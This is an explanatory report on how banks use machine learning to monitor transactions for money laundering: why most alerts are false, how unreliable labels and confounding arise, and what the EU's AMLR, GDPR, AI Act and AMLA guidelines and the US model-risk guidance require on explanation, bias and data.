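# Explainability, bias and confounding requirements for machine learning in anti-money laundering

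## How banks use machine learning to look for money laundering

Money laundering is the handling of criminal proceeds, usually in ways that make the money look lawful. Officials at the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimate that it amounts to 2.1 to 4% of the world economy, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, a review of the technical literature (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, expects banks to know who their customers are and how much risk each one carries. Banks must also watch for suspicious behaviour and report it. They automate part of this work through transaction monitoring, which searches customers' payments and behaviour for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing.

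Most banks still run transaction monitoring on fixed rules, according to *JevRisk* (2026), a paper on scoring customers' risk with a language model. Machine learning, in which software derives its criteria from past data, is taking over part of the work. Legislators and supervisors ask banks that use machine learning to be able to explain the model, show that it does not treat groups of customers unfairly, and check that it has not picked up a misleading association in the data, with stricter demands where the risk is higher.

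### From a payment to a report

The Dutch Banking Association's white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026) describes a typical rule that raises an alert when a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. A café owner who pays €12,000 in cash into her account would trigger this alert, which marks a customer or payment for review. In the Netherlands, the system raises the alert after the payment has gone through.

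An analyst then opens the alert and looks for a plausible explanation. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst can treat the behaviour as benign, escalate it for a deeper investigation, or report it. If the café's takings account for the cash, the analyst closes the alert. If the bank cannot reasonably exclude money laundering, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit. The unit analyses the report, adds its own information and passes what it judges suspicious to law enforcement. Dutch banks file "unusual activity reports" instead until July 2027, when they will switch to SARs.

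The café owner may learn little of this, because banks may not disclose information about alerts. She may notice a request to explain where the money came from, a delayed payment or, at worst, a letter closing her account. Jensen and Iosifidis put the share of false alerts at up to 98% or more, so most of the people analysts investigate, like her, have done nothing that the bank will report.

### Rules and models

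A rule like the one on cash tests a single behaviour against a fixed number. Anyone, including an auditor, can understand it, but people can also get round it by paying in €4,000 on three different days, a trick known as structuring or smurfing. The bank can add a second rule that counts deposits per week, which may be enough for a simple scheme. This approach works less well for schemes such as VAT carousel fraud, which show up in many signs that are each weak on their own.

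Supervised models consider many features at once. These are numbers that describe the customer's behaviour, such as total cash paid in over a month, how many people she pays and how regularly she pays her taxes. For each past case, the bank also supplies a label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict, such as whether a SAR followed. Jensen and Iosifidis write the model's output as a probability, F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), where x stands for the features and y = 1 means that someone should report the case. The system raises an alert whenever F(x) reaches a threshold ε. A deposit of €12,000 could score low for a café with steady card takings and high for a student with no income, a distinction the cash rule cannot make.

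Unsupervised models do not use labels. Some group customers with similar behaviour, and others measure how much a customer differs from everybody else. In one study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, a neural network compressed and then rebuilt the records of 819,990 Brazilian export firms. Such a network rebuilds common patterns more accurately than unusual ones, so the researchers used the size of the error as a measure of risk and picked out 20 firms. However, unusual behaviour is mostly innocent. *JevRisk* points out that these detectors score how unusual the activity is but do not assess whether it fits what the bank knows about the customer. The Dutch Banking Association reports that they generally produce more false alerts than supervised models. They are useful for seeking out schemes that nobody has labelled yet.

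### Three jobs for a model

A triage model scores alerts that rules have already raised, and may close low-scoring ones without an analyst reading them. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), Eddin, Bono and colleagues tested one on a real bank's data, which covered about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts over roughly a year. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious. Their first model used around 100 features that summarised money sent and received over periods from one day to two months. With the threshold set to remove 80% of the false alerts, it kept close to 80% of the true ones. Adding features that counted each account's counterparties, and those counterparties' own counterparties, raised the share of true alerts kept by 11.6 percentage points, to over 90%.

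That is a large saving in analysts' time, though most of the team worked for Feedzai, a company that sells such software, and the data came from a single bank. However, analysts would miss up to a tenth of the suspicious accounts that the rules had caught. A triage model can't make up for this by finding suspicious accounts that the rules missed, because it scores only what the rules have flagged.

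An alert-generating model scores every customer in its scope and raises alerts itself, so it can find behaviour that no rule describes. A bank may build one general model for all kinds of laundering, or several small models that each cover a single risk. Small models make it easier to tell an analyst which risk drove an alert, but they tend to miss combinations of risks, such as cash deposits followed by transfers to a high-risk country, because the bank trains them separately.

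The third kind of model produces a risk score for the customer as a whole, often just low, medium or high. Banks commonly use it to decide how often to recheck the customer's information. Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard (2025), in *Improving client risk classification with machine learning*, found that accounting data and credit scores made such ratings much more accurate. A bank may also feed the customer risk score into its monitoring model as a feature, in which case a mistake in the rating carries over into the alerts.

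### Why most alerts are false

Recall and precision measure how well these models work. Recall is the share of truly suspicious cases that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly suspicious. Because launderers are rare, even a model with high recall usually has very low precision.

Take a bank with 1,000,000 customers of whom 0.1%, or 1,000, launder money. Its model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one innocent customer in a hundred. That sounds like a good model. It catches 800 launderers. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent customers, which is 9,990 people. Of 10,790 alerts, 800 are true, a precision of about 7.4%. In general:

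precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The main reason for the low precision is the low base rate, the share of launderers among all customers. If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the same model would reach a precision of about 45%. For half of its alerts to be correct at the original base rate, the bank would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.08%. Overall accuracy is useless as a guide because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of customers.

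Triage is an easier task because the rules have already concentrated the suspicious cases, to nearly 3% of alerts in the data of Eddin and colleagues. Of 10,000 such alerts, about 300 would be true. A model that keeps 90% of the true alerts and a fifth of the false ones leaves 270 true alerts among 2,210, a precision of about 12%. But the 90% recall covers only the laundering that the rules caught. If the rules caught half of all the laundering at the bank, the rules and the model together catch 45%.

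A lower threshold catches more launderers but also puts more innocent people under review. The size of the investigation team often determines where the threshold is set. The Wolfsberg Group, an industry group of banks, warns in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that aiming for 100% recall of past SARs ("no SAR left behind") leads to an ineffective system. The Dutch Banking Association takes the same view. Both groups represent banks, which pay for the analysts, but the trade-off between recall and false alerts supports their view.

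Once a model is running, a bank can measure precision directly because analysts review the alerts. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on customers nobody reviewed. Banks estimate it by investigating a sample of cases that scored just below the threshold. These estimates are rough because the samples tend to be small and analysts often use a shortened review, without contacting the customer.

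### What the labels record

Unlike in the worked example, banks do not know who the launderers are. Their labels instead record whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank filed a SAR, or whether it dropped the customer. The Dutch Banking Association writes that there is "no gold standard", and that the later outcomes are not necessarily more accurate than the earlier ones. These labels also exist only for customers whom someone investigated.

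Court verdicts would be better labels, but they are scarce. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes models trained at a Norwegian insurer, where 148 claims had ended in a refused payout and a suspicious activity report. According to public court records, none had led to a prosecution for money laundering. These claims were all labelled 1, although the cases differed a good deal. In one, the electronics of a damaged sports car carried the identity of a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, the suspicion of laundering rested mainly on a household's income being too low for the goods it claimed to have lost, and the investigator did not think it necessary to ask for bank statements.

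The choice of label changes what the model finds. When Goldar and colleagues trained on the laundering cases alone, the model placed about 53% of them among the 2 to 6% of claims it ranked most suspicious. When they added some 3,400 claims from fraud investigations as positive examples, the figure rose to about 65%, even though the added claims were examples of fraud rather than laundering.

Analysts' judgement is also an unreliable basis. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, showed experts and novices real transactions whose outcome in court was known, and asked how likely each was to be laundering. Both groups were overconfident, the experts slightly more so, and both preferred a false alarm to a miss. The novices got slightly more cases right. The experiment may underestimate the experts, because a short written case contains less information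 than a bank's files, but it gives no reason to assume their decisions are correct.

Banks' incentives reinforce their analysts' caution. The Wolfsberg Group describes "defensive" filing, in which a bank reports a doubtful case because it could get into trouble for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily. Better feedback from the authorities could correct this, but banks receive little. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that Germany's financial intelligence unit received a record number of reports in 2025 and passed on markedly fewer analyses. A model with 90% recall against past SARs has therefore flagged 90% of the cases the bank previously reported as suspicious, but it is unknown how much laundering those cases involved.

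Labels also arrive late, because investigations take time. Eddin and colleagues tried features that measure how close an account is to known suspicious accounts. These features raised recall by 13.4 percentage points when the labels were available immediately, but by at most 6.4 points when the labels came a week later.

### The risk-based approach

With so many false alerts and so few analysts, a bank has to choose where to look. The governing principle is the risk-based approach, which means controls should be strongest where the risk of laundering is highest. This approach is part of *The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012), a set of standards that countries put into effect through their own laws and that FATF last amended in June 2026. In February 2025 FATF revised Recommendation 1 to put more weight on proportionality, and countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where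 the risk is lower. FATF (2025) gave financial inclusion as the reason, since about 1.4 billion people have no bank account and heavy checks on low-risk customers help to keep them out.

People in the field also apply the phrase to the models themselves, meaning that a model should get more scrutiny the more harm its errors could do. The Dutch Banking Association's account of human oversight follows this logic. An analyst reviews each alert from a model that only raises them, and staff check a random sample of the alerts that a model closes. If models ever filed SARs without a person's decision, the association would want strict quality checks, because a report can harm an individual. Banks that validate models rank them in a similar way.

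The two senses can call for different amounts of effort. A model that covers only ordinary salary accounts deserves little effort under the first sense, because the risk of laundering is low, but a lot under the second if it can lead to frozen payments for a million people.

### Why explanation, bias and confounding matter

The analyst of the café owner's case can't tell where to start from a score of 0.97 alone, but can if told that 80% of the score came from cash paid in over the last three months. Explanation matters just as much when the model closes an alert without an analyst, because the bank still has to account for the decision to ignore it. Eddin and colleagues argue that triage does not reduce explainability, because a rule raised every alert. This holds only for alerts that analysts read, since the rule explains why an alert arose but not why the model closed it. Bias can arise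 when features such as transfers abroad act as proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute like nationality without naming it. A model may then flag foreign customers more often. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that part of such a gap may reflect behaviour that the bank treats as a legitimate sign of risk, so the bank has to test whether that behaviour accounts for the whole gap. Confounding occurs when a common cause makes two things look related although neither causes the other. Goldar and colleagues saw this danger in their own data, where the number of investigated claims rose and fell over the years, perhaps with staffing or regulatory pressure. If premiums happened to be high in a year of many investigations, a model could learn that high premiums are suspicious. They therefore removed some of the legitimate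 claims from periods with few investigations, so that the dates of the legitimate and investigated claims roughly matched.

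## What European Union law requires of these models

Banks in the European Union that run these models must comply with three laws. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, (EU) 2024/1624 or AMLR, is the only one written specifically to address money laundering, and it applies from 10 July 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses that does not include laundering detection. All three bind banks directly, without national legislation. The EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) also issues guidelines on complying with the AMLR, and published its final guidelines on monitoring on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*).

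National laws based on an older directive govern anti-money laundering until July 2027. But a model that a bank starts building now will probably still be in use then.

### Which data a model may use

The AMLR's rules on automated decisions are in the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). The article also allows banks to process special-category data, and data about criminal convictions and offences, only as far as strictly necessary to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Special-category data are the kinds the GDPR protects most heavily, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation.

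Few monitoring models have a field for religion, but payments can reveal it, for example through a monthly donation to a mosque. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal such facts can also count as special-category data. If that reasoning applies to payment records, the test of strict necessity covers much of a monitoring model's input. A bank that feeds the free text of payment descriptions into its model should then be able to show what the text adds.

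A bank that uses such data must also tell customers that it may do so, take the data from reliable sources, keep them accurate and up to date, and secure them well. Data about crimes must relate to money laundering, the crimes that produced the money, or terrorist financing, and the bank must be able to distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A "negative news" feature that gives a newspaper rumour the same value as a conviction would not meet this last requirement.

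The AMLR's remaining condition is that banks may not use such data for decisions whose outcomes would be biased and discriminatory. Because the rule concerns outcomes, a bank cannot defend itself by citing good intentions. The rule covers only decisions based on the special categories and, through a cross-reference, the criminal data. These do not include nationality or sex, so a model that flags foreign customers too often because it uses nationality as a feature does not obviously breach the rule.

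Other law covers some of this. The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 bars banks from discriminating by nationality or place of residence against consumers legally resident in the Union who want a payment account. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin in access to services. As directives, both apply to banks through national legislation, and neither was written for statistical models.

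Under Article 76, a bank may base decisions on an automated process or AI system only if all the data the system uses were obtained under Chapter III of the AMLR, which covers customer due diligence. This involves checking who a customer is, who owns it, why it wants the account and whether its behaviour is consistent with that information. The chapter also covers ongoing monitoring, so payment data are allowed. Marketing profiles and credit scores obtained for loan applications seem not to be.

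This could make some models less accurate. Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard got much better customer risk ratings by adding accounting data and credit scores. A bank can ask a business for its accounts as part of due diligence, but it would find it harder to justify using the credit score. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), finished on 30 September, set out the information banks must collect for standard, simplified and enhanced checks. Once the European Commission adopts these standards, they will largely determine which customer details a model may use. The final monitoring guidelines are less strict about sources. According to Abbott Pugh, firms may use official registers, commercial data providers or reliable open sources, and AMLA considered prescribing particular registers but decided against it.

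The limit to Chapter III data causes a problem for training. One of the most common ways to train these models is to label past cases by whether the bank filed a SAR, but those labels come from the bank's reporting duty in Article 69, which is in a different chapter. Read literally, the limit would make this method unlawful. The wording also allows a more workable reading, in which the limit covers only the data the system takes in when it scores a customer.

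### Which decisions need a person and an explanation

Article 76 permits decisions that result from automated processes or from "processes involving AI systems". This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. If an analyst closes an account after reading a model's score, the decision results from a process involving an AI system, even though a person made it.

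For some decisions the bank must also ensure meaningful human intervention, so that the decision is accurate and appropriate. Industry summaries tend to give a longer list of these than the article does. The article covers:

- entering into a business relationship, or refusing to enter into or maintain one
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the bank
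- raising or lowering the extent of due diligence on a customer

The list covers acceptances as well as refusals, so it includes a bank's automatic opening of accounts for applicants with low scores. It also covers customer risk scoring whenever a new rating leads to heavier or lighter checks. It does not cover filing a SAR, raising an alert or delaying a payment from an existing customer's account, although the GDPR may still require human review of a payment delay that does serious harm if no person was involved.

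Closing an alert is harder to classify. Ongoing monitoring is itself a due diligence measure, so if a triage model closes a customer's alerts month after month without anyone reading them, one could argue that the bank has reduced the extent of its due diligence. The bank would answer that it monitored the customer in full and found nothing. The bank's answer fits the wording better, and it also fits AMLA's draft guidelines, which allow automatic closing under certain conditions.

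The right to an explanation covers more decisions than the duty of human intervention. Customers may obtain an explanation of any decision under the paragraph, listed or not, and may challenge it, except "in relation to a report", meaning a SAR. The café owner whose €12,000 deposit led the bank to restrict her account could ask why, but if the restriction followed a SAR, the bank will have to work out how much it can tell her. The explanation need not describe how the model works. The Court of Justice has already ruled on how much the GDPR's similar right requires.

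### Why the AI Act leaves laundering detection out

Laundering detection is not high-risk under the AI Act because no entry in Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers it. The nearest entry, point 5(b), covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. That exception is not why laundering detection falls outside the list, since laundering is a different offence from fraud and the exception only narrows the creditworthiness entry, which does not cover laundering detection anyway. Laundering detection would become high-risk if the bank reused a laundering score to decide on loans, because the score would then help to assess creditworthiness.

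Point 6 of the annex, on law enforcement, could come closer to covering these models. It covers systems that assess a person's risk of offending, but only if law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns for privacy, describes anti-laundering work as a public task that the state has handed to private firms. On that view, a bank could be seen as acting on behalf of law enforcement. The ordinary legal reading is that a bank monitors customers to meet its own duty.

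Recitals 58 and 59 of the AI Act bear on whether a bank's anti-laundering models are high-risk. Recitals give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they do not bind by themselves, though authorities and courts read the articles in their light. Recital 58 states that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. Since it is about fraud, it helps banks here only by analogy. Recital 59 is more relevant because it keeps financial intelligence units out of the law enforcement category when they analyse information under anti-laundering law. It would be odd if a bank's search that led to a SAR were high-risk when the unit's analysis of that SAR was not.

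Recital 42 supports the opposite reading. It explains the Act's ban, in Article 5, on predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and says that characteristics such as nationality, place of birth and place of residence should not be enough for such a prediction. It exempts tools that use suspicious transactions to look for financial fraud by *undertakings*, a term that covers company customers more clearly than private ones. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give a bank's screening for money laundering as an example and say it should be based on objective, verifiable data. Most transaction monitoring uses such data, because it scores what customers have done with their money. The risk of breaching the ban is greater for a customer risk score computed when an account is opened, because the bank knows the customer's nationality, address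 and occupation but has seen no payments.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It deferred the duties for high-risk systems (until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III), added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers. It did not add money-laundering detection to Annex III.

Under a new Article 4a, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank cannot use this permission to test whether its monitoring model flags one ethnic group too often, because the model is not high-risk. The bank would need something like the wider permission in the Commission's original proposal, which covered providers and deployers of other AI systems where necessary and proportionate.

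### Whether this leaves a gap

Suppose a bank refuses the café owner a loan because of a credit model, and later closes her account because of a laundering model. From December 2027, the credit model's supplier must have examined its training data for bias, documented the system and designed it so that people can oversee it. The bank must have assessed the effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The AI Act imposes none of these duties for the laundering model, although she can live without the loan more easily than without the account. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, said in an opinion published in August 2026 and quoted by Privacy First that someone who is refused a current account cannot take full part in society. This difference in duties is hard to reconcile with the Act's stated aim, in the text published by the Council of the EU,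 of a consistent and high level of protection throughout the Union.

The AMLR and the GDPR already largely fill the gap for explanation and human review. Article 76 of the AMLR gives customers a right to challenge the decision, whereas the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of high-risk decisions but no right to challenge them. Article 76 also applies almost five months before the AI Act's high-risk duties. The GDPR adds a duty of fairness and, for profiling on this scale, requires an impact assessment before the processing starts.

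The reply is weaker on bias, because neither law requires a bank to examine its training data for bias before deploying a model, whereas the AI Act requires this for credit scoring. It is also weak on suppliers, because the AI Act puts duties on the maker of a high-risk system, while the AMLR puts them on the bank alone. A bank that buys its model therefore has to obtain the necessary information by contract. It is also unclear who would enforce the ban on discrimination. The Council of State noted that the new rules contain this ban but do not specify how it will work in practice or who will monitor compliance.

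Banks have done some of this work voluntarily. The Dutch Banking Association's white paper includes a fairness risk assessment, ways of measuring bias and steps for handling unfairness. Privacy First concluded from the same paper that the banks see no need to explain anything to their customers. Its criticism seems too sweeping, but Privacy First is right that relying on voluntary measures is weak because customers have no say in them.

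### Fairness and the legal ground for training

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a bank must process personal data fairly and be able to demonstrate that it does. This duty covers all personal data, including nationality and sex, which the bias rule in Article 76 does not cover. Under Recital 71, banks should keep profiling fair by using appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correcting factors that make the data inaccurate, keeping the risk of errors low, and preventing discriminatory effects. The GDPR sets no threshold for acceptable differences between groups. If a bank's model flags one nationality three times as often as another, the bank will have to justify the difference if the data protection authority asks.

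The GDPR also requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Scoring current customers is fairly easy to justify, because the law obliges banks to monitor them. Training a model is harder to justify, because it uses the past records of hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent and some no longer customers, to build a tool. There is dispute over which ground covers this.

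Banks would prefer to rely on legal obligation as the lawful basis for training a model. The argument is that they must monitor effectively and a trained model does this better than fixed rules, so the obligation covers training. But the processing has to be *necessary* for the obligation, and no law obliges a bank to use machine learning, so training is optional if fixed rules are enough to comply.

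The usual alternative is legitimate interest, under which the bank weighs its interest against those of the people in the data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that this ground can support training AI models if the developer passes a test of purpose, necessity and balance. It also warned that unlawful training can affect whether a firm may lawfully use the model afterwards. Relying on legitimate interest gives customers a right to object. A bank can override an objection if it has compelling grounds, but it has to consider each objection. If it removed everyone who objected, customers' choices would partly determine who was in the training data.

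A few would instead rely on a public task as the legal basis for processing personal data. This fits the description of anti-laundering work as fighting crime for the state, but the task must be laid down in law, and relying on it gives customers the right to object.

Processing special-category data requires a separate exception as well as one of these grounds. Article 76 provides one, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. Strict necessity is easier to show for using a model to check the payment description on a suspicious transfer than for training it on ten million descriptions.

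Under Article 76, banks may process data on the basis of the AMLR only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and never for commercial purposes. A bank that trains its own monitoring model complies with this limit, but it is much more doubtful whether a software company does when it uses data from several client banks to improve a product it sells.

### What AMLA expects of banks that use AI

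AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) opened on 3 June and closed three months later. Guidelines rank below the AMLR and binding technical standards. They create no new obligations but shape what national supervisors will expect, according to Vestlane, which sells compliance software to fund managers.

The following points on AI come from the June draft. Banks should check them against the final text, where at least the paragraph numbers have changed. For example, the duty to be able to detect sanctions evasion moved from paragraph 34 to paragraph 42.

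According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, the draft allows manual, automated or mixed monitoring, provided that it is explainable, regularly tested, documented and proportionate to the firm's size and risk. Firms should still assess whether machine learning or other advanced tools would help them detect laundering. AMLA looks at whether a firm picks up relevant risks and escalates them promptly, and does not treat owning such a tool as proof that it does.

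Banks that do use these tools need safeguards proportionate to the risk. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026), lists governance, documentation, staff training and human oversight among them. Banks must also be able to explain the tool's role, functioning and outputs to supervisors. According to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), paragraph 90 confirms that full technical interpretability is not required. A bank could therefore use a large neural network without being able to follow every calculation, if it can explain what the network is for, what drives its alerts and where it tends to go wrong.

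Under a rule specific to triage models, banks may let software close alerts only where the automated analysis has found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material indicator of risk. Read strictly, this standard is hard to meet. The alert was raised because the activity was unusual by some rule's measure, and a low score from the triage model means that the case is probably innocent, not that it shows no sign of risk. In the test by Eddin and colleagues, a model that removed most false alerts also dropped up to a tenth of the suspicious accounts. It is hard to tell whether a supervisor would accept that rate under this wording.

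CMS reports that firms should regularly review and stress-test their monitoring in light of its actual performance, the results of past escalations and SARs, and new threats. When a firm materially changes its monitoring logic or analytical methods, it should follow a documented plan for the transition and for validating the new approach. Replacing the €10,000 cash rule with a model would surely be a material change, but retraining the same model on another year of data might not be, which matters to a bank that retrains every month.

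Under paragraph 93 of the draft, firms should also document and mitigate flaws in the quality, accuracy, attribution or completeness of data where these materially affect the results. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing confounding. The fluctuating number of investigations that Goldar and colleagues found in their insurer's records is arguably such a flaw, because cases that nobody investigated are missing from the labels. But a model trained on perfectly accurate and complete data could still wrongly treat a common cause as a sign of laundering.

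### Objections from industry and from privacy campaigners

The Electronic Money Association, whose members include PayPal, Revolut and Stripe, supports the use of AI but wanted AMLA to state that it is not compulsory. It argued that firms should have to consider whether advanced tools suit them, but be free to conclude that they don't. Privacy First read paragraph 28 of the draft, on detecting changes in a customer's circumstances, as obliging firms to use automated systems unless they can show that this is impossible. The two organisations have opposite interests, but both saw pressure towards automation in the text. In CMS's milder summary, firms add automation where this is justified.

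A clear statement that nobody has to use machine learning would protect small firms, but it would also weaken the argument that training a model is necessary to meet a legal obligation. The association's response does not address this second effect.

The Electronic Money Association's other main concern was about tools bought from suppliers. Paragraph 91 makes firms responsible for having enough information about a supplier's product to oversee, challenge and explain it. The association asked how much information is enough when the product contains a secret algorithm, as blockchain analysis tools often do. It proposed that a firm should have to understand the tool's role, outputs, main assumptions and limits, but should not need access to its source code, parameters or training data.

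This is reasonable for explanation and for much of the testing for bias, since a bank can run its own customers through a closed product and compare how often it flags each group. But it concedes too much on confounding. If the supplier trained the product on alerts from banks that scrutinised one group of customers more than others, the bank needs to know how those labels were produced, and tests of the output alone may not reveal that. A description of the training data would be enough, and the supplier would not have to share the data.

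Privacy First wants AMLA to prohibit automated risk profiling for detecting crime, arguing that nobody has shown it to be effective while the discrimination is well documented. It cites Amnesty International's report *Automating suspicion* and the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which in May 2026 called on the government to stop data-driven profiling for fraud and crime. It also cites the Dutch Court of Audit, which in March found that the benefits of banks' anti-laundering work were unknown. If such systems ever become mature enough, Privacy First would want a full right to challenge them, independent assessment and an ombudsman with access to confidential information.

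AMLA could not have granted Privacy First's main request, because Article 76 expressly permits decisions that involve AI and guidelines cannot forbid what the regulation allows. The evidence is also less direct than Privacy First suggests. The State Commission was addressing the government, and Privacy First itself extended the point to banks. The Court of Audit's finding applies to banks' anti-laundering work as a whole, so it is as much an argument against rule-based systems as against models.

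Privacy First's narrower criticisms are more convincing. The consultation questions covered the burden on firms but not the burden on their customers. Privacy First also points out that the draft's section on automated monitoring does not say that human intervention must be *meaningful*, and that people readily believe a computer that confirms what they already suspect. The AMLR's requirement still applies, but only to the listed decisions, and the guidelines would have been the natural place to describe meaningful review of an alert. The draft also counted changes in identity details as a reason to review a customer, and Privacy First asked what a change in nationality has to do with crime. A model that uses such changes as features has a direct link to a protected attribute.

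Some of the requests failed. The Electronic Money Association asked AMLA to delete the passage on sanctions evasion, and Privacy First asked it to delete the list of information sources. Abbott Pugh's quotations from the final guidelines show that both the passage and the list remain.

### The duties and their sources

None of the three laws mentions confounding, so banks have to derive the duty to address it from general rules on accuracy and sound method. The entries for AMLA describe the June 2026 draft.

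| Duty | Source | What the bank must do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | AMLR, Article 76(5)(c) | Explain decisions to customers and let them challenge these, except in relation to a SAR | Yes, from 10 July 2027 |
| Explain | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Give meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions with serious effects | Yes, now, with some exceptions in national law |
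| Explain | AMLA guidelines | Explain the role, functioning and outputs of a tool to supervisors | No, but supervisors will expect it |
| Avoid bias | AMLR, Article 76(2)(c) | Take no decisions that lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes on the basis of sensitive data | Yes, from 10 July 2027 |
| Avoid bias | GDPR, Article 5 | Process all personal data fairly | Yes, now |
| Avoid bias | GDPR, recital 71 | Prevent discriminatory effects of profiling | Not by itself; it guides how courts read the articles |
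| Avoid bias | Payment Accounts and Race Equality Directives | Do not discriminate by nationality, residence or ethnic origin in access to accounts or services | Yes, through national law |
| Avoid bias | AI Act, Article 10 | Examine training data for bias and correct it | No, because laundering detection is not high-risk |
| Control data | AMLR, Article 76(1) and (5)(a) | Use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only due diligence data for automated decisions | Yes, from 10 July 2027 |
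| Control data | GDPR, Articles 5 and 6 | Have a legal ground, including for training, and keep data accurate and to the minimum | Yes, now |
| Control confounding | GDPR, recital 71 | Use appropriate statistical procedures and keep the risk of errors low | Not by itself |
| Control confounding | AMLA guidelines | Mitigate material flaws in the data, test regularly, and validate changes of method | No, but supervisors will expect it |

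## What guidance outside the European Union requires

Outside the European Union, supervisors set out most of their expectations for these models in guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or uses it for the wrong purpose. Supervisors wrote this guidance mainly for credit and trading models. It also applies to transaction monitoring because it covers models in general, but it rarely addresses problems specific to money laundering, such as labels that record suspicion rather than guilt.

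### The American guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and in 2021 the three agencies added a statement on how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the guidance and dropped the statement, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

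The 2021 statement let banks decide whether a monitoring system counted as a model, provided they managed it soundly either way. The new guidance does not mention money laundering, so monitoring models now fall under its general principles.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It is not binding, and under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but it included no such assurance, and examiners judged banks against it.

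A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely because its validation of a triage model departs from the guidance. The examiner could step in if the model closed so many true alerts that the bank failed to report suspicious activity as the law requires.

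Banks are to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the business relies on its output. The agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, so monitoring models should rank among the riskiest.

However, the agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, where the 2011 text had "adverse consequences" without that limit. If a model wrongly leads the bank to freeze the café owner's account, she suffers most of the harm and the bank loses very little. Read literally, the new definition covers her loss only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business for the bank.

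The guidance mentions interpretability once and does not mention bias. Validators may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others when it is impractical to assess the theory behind it. A bank could follow this advice by benchmarking a neural network against a simpler model, without giving reasons for any alert.

The guidance covers data in more detail. Testing may include a critical review of the quality and relevance of the inputs, and a bank that buys a model should understand the supplier's design and development data. The agencies accept that suppliers may keep their code, data and methods secret, so the bank will often have to rely on a description.

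### Which tools the American guidance leaves out

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules if no such theory underlies their design or use. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount is therefore not a model. A customer risk rating that adds two points for a cash business and three for a high-risk country is not a model either if staff chose the points by judgement, but it probably is one if the bank estimated them by regression on past SARs.

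Rules with thresholds derived from data are harder to classify. Suppose a bank flags cash deposits above $8,700 because 99% of its customers' deposits are smaller. The threshold has a statistical basis, but the rule is hardly complex and produces an alert rather than an estimate, so the more natural reading of the definition excludes the rule.

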